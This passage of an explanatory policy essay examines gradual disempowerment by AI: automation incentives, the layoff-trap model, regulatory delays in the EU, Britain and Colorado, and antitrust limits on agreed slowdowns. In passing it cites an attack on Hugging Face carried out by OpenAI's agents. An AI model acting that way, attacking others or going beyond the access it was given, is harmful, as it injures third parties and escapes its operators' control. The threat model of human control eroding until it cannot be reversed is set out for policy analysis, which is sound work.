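3. As wages shrink, governments come to live on taxes from AI profits and have less need of their citizens' work and cooperation.
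4. Firms that profit from AI spend some of the money on weakening rules and changing public opinion, which lets them automate further.
5. The institutions that people could have used to resist therefore weaken together, until nobody can reverse the process.

Kulveit and colleagues expect several of the brakes, including mandatory human oversight and limits on what AI may own, to "serve mostly as stopgaps". The more money a limit costs firms, the harder they will work to get around it. A country that is alone in adopting strict limits may also end up poorer and weaker than the others.

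### A rival with no union

The invented claims department shows how competition could reward replacing people. With a union and a duty to have a person sign off, the insurer faced $3.9 million in first-year costs to save $3.6 million, so it waited. A new insurer with neither would avoid the $0.8 million labor dispute and the $0.5 million for sign-off, leaving $2.6 million in liability and lost business. It would gain $1.0 million a year by automating and could undercut the older insurer by up to $10 a claim.

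That is less of a threat than it sounds, because a saving of $10 a claim, spread over two million policies, would cut each policyholder's price by only 50 cents a year, and hardly anyone changes insurer for that. The new insurer would probably gain more customers by spending the money on advertising. In a business where wages make up most of the price, such as translation, the same proportional saving in labor would let a rival take customers much faster.

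The older insurer also needs a more accurate AI than the new one before it gains from automating. The new insurer gains as long as its AI makes fewer than 1,500 more errors a year than human adjusters would, while the older one gains only if its AI makes fewer than 850 more. Between those figures, only the new insurer automates. Below 850, both do, and the union and the sign-off duty affect only how much the older insurer gains.

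The older insurer doesn't have to wait for that. It could start a subsidiary with no union contract, send its claims to an outside contractor or move the work to a place with looser rules. It could also lobby to change the rule. Uber both entered the taxi business and lobbied over its rules. New York had limited the number of taxis for decades by requiring a medallion for each, and a medallion cost more than $1 million in 2014. Uber's drivers worked under a different license that didn't limit their number. By 2018 a medallion was worth about $200,000. That August the city capped the number of cars in the new services, which already had around 80,000, compared with fewer than 14,000 taxis.

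Whether a rival can escape a brake depends largely on what brings a firm under the rule.

| What brings a firm under the rule | Example | How a rival escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company was formed | The natural-person requirement for directors | Form the company elsewhere |
| Where the work takes place | Dismissal law; Hyundai's union in Korea | Move the work, as Hyundai can to Georgia |
| Whether the employer signed a contract | The Hollywood agreements | Never sign |
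| Where the customer is | California's law on denying medical care; robotaxi permits | Give up those customers, or get the rule changed |

When a rule depends on the customer's location, firms can't undercut their rivals by operating from somewhere else. An insurer in Texas that sells health plans in California needs a licensed clinician to deny care there, just as a Californian insurer does. If every insurer in a market had to pay $5 a claim for sign-off, the cost would be 25 cents a policy, and none of them would gain an advantage by complaining about it. The EU's AI Act similarly covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems or the output of those systems. For rules of this kind, the claim that careful firms fall behind is much weaker than Kulveit and colleagues make it sound.

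But these rules mostly protect people from decisions about *them*. A carmaker abroad could let AI decide what to build, whom to hire and which suppliers to use, and still sell its cars in Europe. Governments sometimes block goods because of how they were made. Since 2022 the United States has presumed that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labor, and it stops them at the border unless the importer proves otherwise. But customs officers already struggle to establish who picked the cotton in a shirt, and it would be harder to establish whether a foreign manager made a decision or merely approved an AI's.

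### The AI layoff trap

Competition may also lead firms to automate more than is good for them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Workers are also customers, so each layoff slightly reduces the revenue of every company that sells to them. The firm that lays someone off keeps all the savings in wages but bears only a small part of the lost revenue.

The model has N identical firms in one industry. People do all the work at first, at a wage of w per task. AI can do a task for c, so automating it saves s = w − c. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, and a number k measures how fast the difficulty rises. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. Those who lose their jobs recover a share η of their lost wages from new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

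ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

Because the firms split the industry's sales equally, a firm that automates a task loses only ℓ/N of its own revenue. It maximizes its profit by automating a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, whatever the others do. The share that would maximize the firms' combined profit is lower, (s − ℓ)/k.

One of the paper's numerical examples has seven firms, a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3 per task, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1. The saving s is 0.7 and the lost demand ℓ is 0.35. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if they stopped at 35%. Automation adds about 6.1% of the original wage bill to each firm's profit at 35%, compared with 1.6% at 65%. A firm that automates nothing while the others automate 65% does worse than in either case, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales and it saves nothing on wages. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it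 would bear the whole loss of demand. The excess automation grows with the number of competitors.

In the model, AI that produces more per task makes the problem worse. Each firm expects to take customers from the others by automating further, but because they all do it, none gains any. Falling wages can make automation less attractive, but they don't eliminate the excess automation.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies:

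| Policy | What it does in the model |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates, so the choice stays the same |
| Tax on profits | Takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm chooses, so the choice stays the same |
| Retraining | Raises η and shrinks the excess; removes it only if displaced workers recover all their income |
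| Sharing profits with workers | Returns some of the lost spending to the industry, but not all |
| Agreement among firms | Works only if every firm joins, and each would gain by breaking it |
| Tax on each automated task | Removes the excess if the tax equals ℓ(1 − 1/N) |

The tax works because it charges a firm for the demand its layoffs take from its rivals. In the example the right rate is 30% of the wage, so a firm that automated the work of someone earning $50,000 a year would pay $15,000 a year in tax. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later.

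The conclusion that only a tax works applies to these six policies, which don't include direct limits. In the same model, a law that capped automation at 35% would reduce it by as much as the tax would. A human-decision rule also acts partly like the tax, because the $5 sign-off is a charge on every claim the AI handles, paid to reviewers instead of the government.

Some of the assumptions are hard to accept for a single industry. Claims adjusters, for example, don't spend half their income on insurance. If they spend 3%, an insurer that lays them off barely affects its rivals' sales, and the excess nearly disappears. The effect could be large across the whole economy, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue, but it would also depend on how much owners spend and whether governments and central banks respond to falling demand. In an extension of their model, owners' spending narrows the gap but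 usually doesn't close it. They also say layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which the effect would be visible.

A bigger problem with using the tax as a brake on handing over decisions is that it corrects excess automation, and there may be no excess to correct as AI gets easier to install. If k in the example falls from 1 to 0.35, the firms' combined profit is highest when they automate everything, and the tax no longer prevents that. The model also treats all tasks alike, but a firm could automate 35% of its tasks, keep most of its staff and still hand over every important decision.

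The paper also warns that one country's tax could push the use of AI abroad. A government considering such a tax therefore has to ask what other governments will do.

### Do governments stop needing people?

Kulveit and colleagues base their claim that AI revenue will make governments indifferent to their citizens partly on a comparison with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. A ruler who doesn't need to tax people has less reason to consult them. Most rich countries are far from that position. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue, and corporate income taxes about 11%. Part of the individual income tax falls on investments, but taxes on wages still supply most of the revenue.

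The evidence from oil is also mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that rising resource income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remains one. But AI might replace many soldiers and officials, which oil revenue doesn't do, so the comparison could understate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

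Pensioners are a better reason for doubt. About a third of US federal spending goes to Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve retired people. Pensioners vote, and politicians are afraid to anger them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers support pensions because they expect to retire, and that nobody has yet seen a democracy in which almost everyone lives on public money. They also point out that taxing AI to support displaced workers gives the government economic power over people who once had some economic leverage over it. But voters apparently don't lose their influence just because they stop working.

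A government can become dependent on companies long before AI pays most of the taxes. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid taxes from Apple. Ireland fought the order in court because it wanted to stay attractive to multinationals, and lost in 2024. Delaware, which gets income from company taxes and fees, has a similar reason to please people who form companies. Both governments still need their citizens, but they also need businesses that could go elsewhere. Competing for those businesses through laws, known as regulatory competition, can therefore weaken a brake on handing firm functions to AI.

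Political spending works more directly. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. That fits the argument well, but not all of the industry's money supports light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules.

### Postponed in Brussels, replaced in Denver

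Governments in Europe and the United States have loosened, delayed or attacked several of the laws meant to keep people involved in decisions.

| Government | What it loosened or delayed | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Moved the AI Act's main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 | The duties themselves; disclosure of chatbots since August 2026 |
| Britain | Lifted most of its ban on fully automated decisions through a 2025 act | Rights to an explanation, to contest the decision and to human intervention |
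| Colorado | Postponed its 2024 AI act, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect | A narrower act, due on January 1, 2027 |
| US federal government | Ordered officials in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws | The state laws, unless courts or Congress override them |

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it became law as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AI used as a safety component in regulated products got an extra year, until August 2028. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports a vote of 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions and describes the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty.

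*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the official reasons: technical standards were late, national governments had been slow to set up their authorities, and compliance had turned out to be more burdensome than expected. Standards matter because a company that follows an official one can presume that it complies with the act. The standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that they had published only one standard for high-risk systems by then.

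Competition was a motive too. The Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* (2026) presents simpler rules as the key to the EU's long-term competitiveness. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) describes the financial industry's response to the delay. The high-risk duties will cover firms such as banks that use AI to judge loan applications.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo regards the act as overregulation and wanted a deeper revision, but a supporter of the act could find the same judgment reassuring. The duty to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems remains, but one related duty is weaker. Firms once had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it, and now have to take measures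 to support that understanding.

Another delay is possible. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on whether the standards were ready, but the Council and Parliament chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Postponing the duties again would therefore take a new law. If most of the standards are still missing in autumn 2027, companies will have the same argument for delay that they had in 2025.

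A separate Commission proposal would loosen Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on fully automated decisions. It would let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. In October 2026 the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on the wider package of data protection changes (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), which still has to be negotiated with Parliament.

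Britain has already gone further. Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a firm could make a significant decision by software alone only under the GDPR's three exceptions. Now, if the data isn't sensitive and the firm provides the safeguards, it can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. Ministers promoted the act as a way to encourage innovation and economic growth. The EU retains some influence, because personal data can flow freely from the EU to Britain only while the Commission considers British protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission renewed that approval in December 2025, so it evidently accepted this much loosening.

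Colorado's first AI act was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators moved the date to June, and in April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. On May 14 the state repealed and replaced it, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Mills reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) that enforcement was still suspended in October because of the suit.

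Business groups are now asking for more time under the new act as well. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to wait at least twelve months after it publishes the final rules (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). If the state won't, the Chamber wants it to phase in the duties, including the duty to provide meaningful human review. The state's attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar pressure from technology companies and banks.

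PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) gives a more favorable interpretation, that the state shifted its focus from the technology to its results. Zweifel-Keegan likewise finds the new act narrower than the old one but still significant for the systems it covers. Both points are fair, but a firm that did nothing to prepare for the 2024 act still turned out to have made a sensible decision, and other firms will have noticed.

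The federal government has tried to remove state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to strip it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The order's main argument was that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies as they compete with foreign rivals. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and in late November 2026 Zweifel-Keegan was still advising companies to prepare for new rules in both Colorado and California on January 1.

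Some states are adding rules. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in official layoff notices whether AI played a part, Mills reports. The EU's amendments also included new bans on AI tools that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. So legislators don't always loosen AI law when business complains. They seem willing to restrict AI when the victims are easy to picture, but much less willing to defend a general duty of oversight whose benefits nobody has seen yet.

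### The case that institutions will set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that better AI will override institutions. They expect changes in people and organizations, more than changes in the technology, to determine how fast AI affects the world. They still accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will probably keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones.

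Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that useful inventions spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI and to spend a growing part of their working lives supervising it. On this view, a firm wins by knowing which decisions it can safely hand over to AI, rather than by being the first to hand them over.

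The invented insurers show why that might be right. The new insurer expected its AI to make 1,000 extra errors a year. If it makes 2,000, liability rises to $4.0 million, total costs reach $4.6 million and the insurer loses $1.0 million a year by automating, so competition rewards the cautious firm. The new insurer could discover this late, because a wrongly refused claim may take years to become a court judgment. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will eventually make better decisions than people about investments and suppliers, and if it does, this protection disappears. The outcome depends on how long open-ended judgment stays difficult for AI and how soon a firm finds out that it was wrong.

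Established businesses can also keep a rule in force for decades if it protects them. Many American states prohibit carmakers from selling directly to the public, which protects independent dealers. Tesla has fought these laws for more than ten years. Texas still has one, although Tesla moved its headquarters there in 2021. Dealers have held out against one of the world's most valuable companies, so doctors and lawyers probably can too.

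But incumbents defend whatever earns them money, and that isn't always human judgment. The rules most likely to have powerful supporters are those that are expensive for newcomers and easy for established companies to satisfy. A large insurer, for example, might support a sign-off duty that hindered start-ups, but it would have no reason to support one that required 22 minutes of careful review on each claim, because it would have to pay the reviewers.

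Accidents can lead to lasting, stricter laws. After a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, Congress passed a law that has required most airline copilots since 2013 to have 1,500 hours of flying time, up from 250. Regional airlines have complained for years that the rule makes pilots scarce, but it covers every American passenger airline, and politicians don't want to explain a repeal to the victims' families.

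That kind of response requires a crash, or something like one. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had a date, a victim and a company to blame, and California sued within four months. By contrast, Cigna's doctors signed hundreds of thousands of denials before anyone outside the company knew how little time they spent on them. If people gradually stop running a company, there may be no single day when the public learns that something has gone wrong. Kapoor and colleagues don't assume that institutions will cope unaided, since they want governments to reform them and to invest in society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

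The evidence so far favors their account of how fast change happens in industries such as medicine and insurance, where firms have used AI for years without handing it the whole business. It is weaker evidence on whether institutions can adapt in time. The EU took eight months just to enact a postponement, and Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research work to leading a quarter of it in less time than that.

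### Can rivals agree to slow down?

In the layoff model, an agreement among competing firms to limit what they hand to AI fails because every firm gains by breaking it. Such an agreement may also be illegal in the United States, where antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, even for a good cause.

AI companies have already run into this problem. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of several rival companies expressed support. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that these public statements amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for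 a narrow waiver to let the companies discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said work on safety didn't need to wait for one.

The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and executives who say similar things in public haven't necessarily made one. American law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation, even if it would reduce competition. The companies therefore face much less legal risk when they ask for a law that slows everyone than when they promise one another to slow down. A formal antitrust exemption for safety talks looks unlikely to get much support from specialists. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

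Antitrust law largely exempts collective bargaining, so a union has more freedom than a company to persuade competing employers to accept the same restriction, as the dockworkers did with the ports. But the Supreme Court limited this exemption in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). A small coal company claimed that the miners' union had agreed with the large producers to accept mechanization and to demand the same high wages from small mines, which couldn't afford them. The Court held that a union loses the exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on others. A union therefore probably couldn't promise a large insurer that it would force a smaller one to keep its adjusters.

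Governments can make binding agreements that companies can't. On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

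Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill, *Business Quarter* reported in December. That order makes sense if Britain fears losing business by acting alone. It also means Britain will ask other countries to keep humans in control while its own rules on automated decisions are looser than they were two years earlier. The G20 includes the United States and China and can't force its members to comply. A promise of human control could also mean very little in a company where a person approves whatever the software recommends, unless the compact says what that person has to do.

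The global minimum tax shows how countries can limit regulatory competition without trusting one another. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories backed a minimum rate of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. If a company's home country charges less, other countries can collect the difference, so a tax haven gains little by refusing to take part. But after the United States threatened to retaliate, negotiators agreed in January 2026 to exempt US-based multinationals from the main international parts of the system.

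A comparable agreement on AI would let countries deny companies access to customers, licenses or public contracts unless they could show that people directed them. Firms would then gain less by moving to a country with no such requirement. But although inspectors can calculate a tax rate from a company's accounts, they can't use those accounts to check whether a director read a report before approving it. Countries would need to agree on a test for that, such as the blind reviews and planted errors that can reveal whether a claims reviewer is paying attention.
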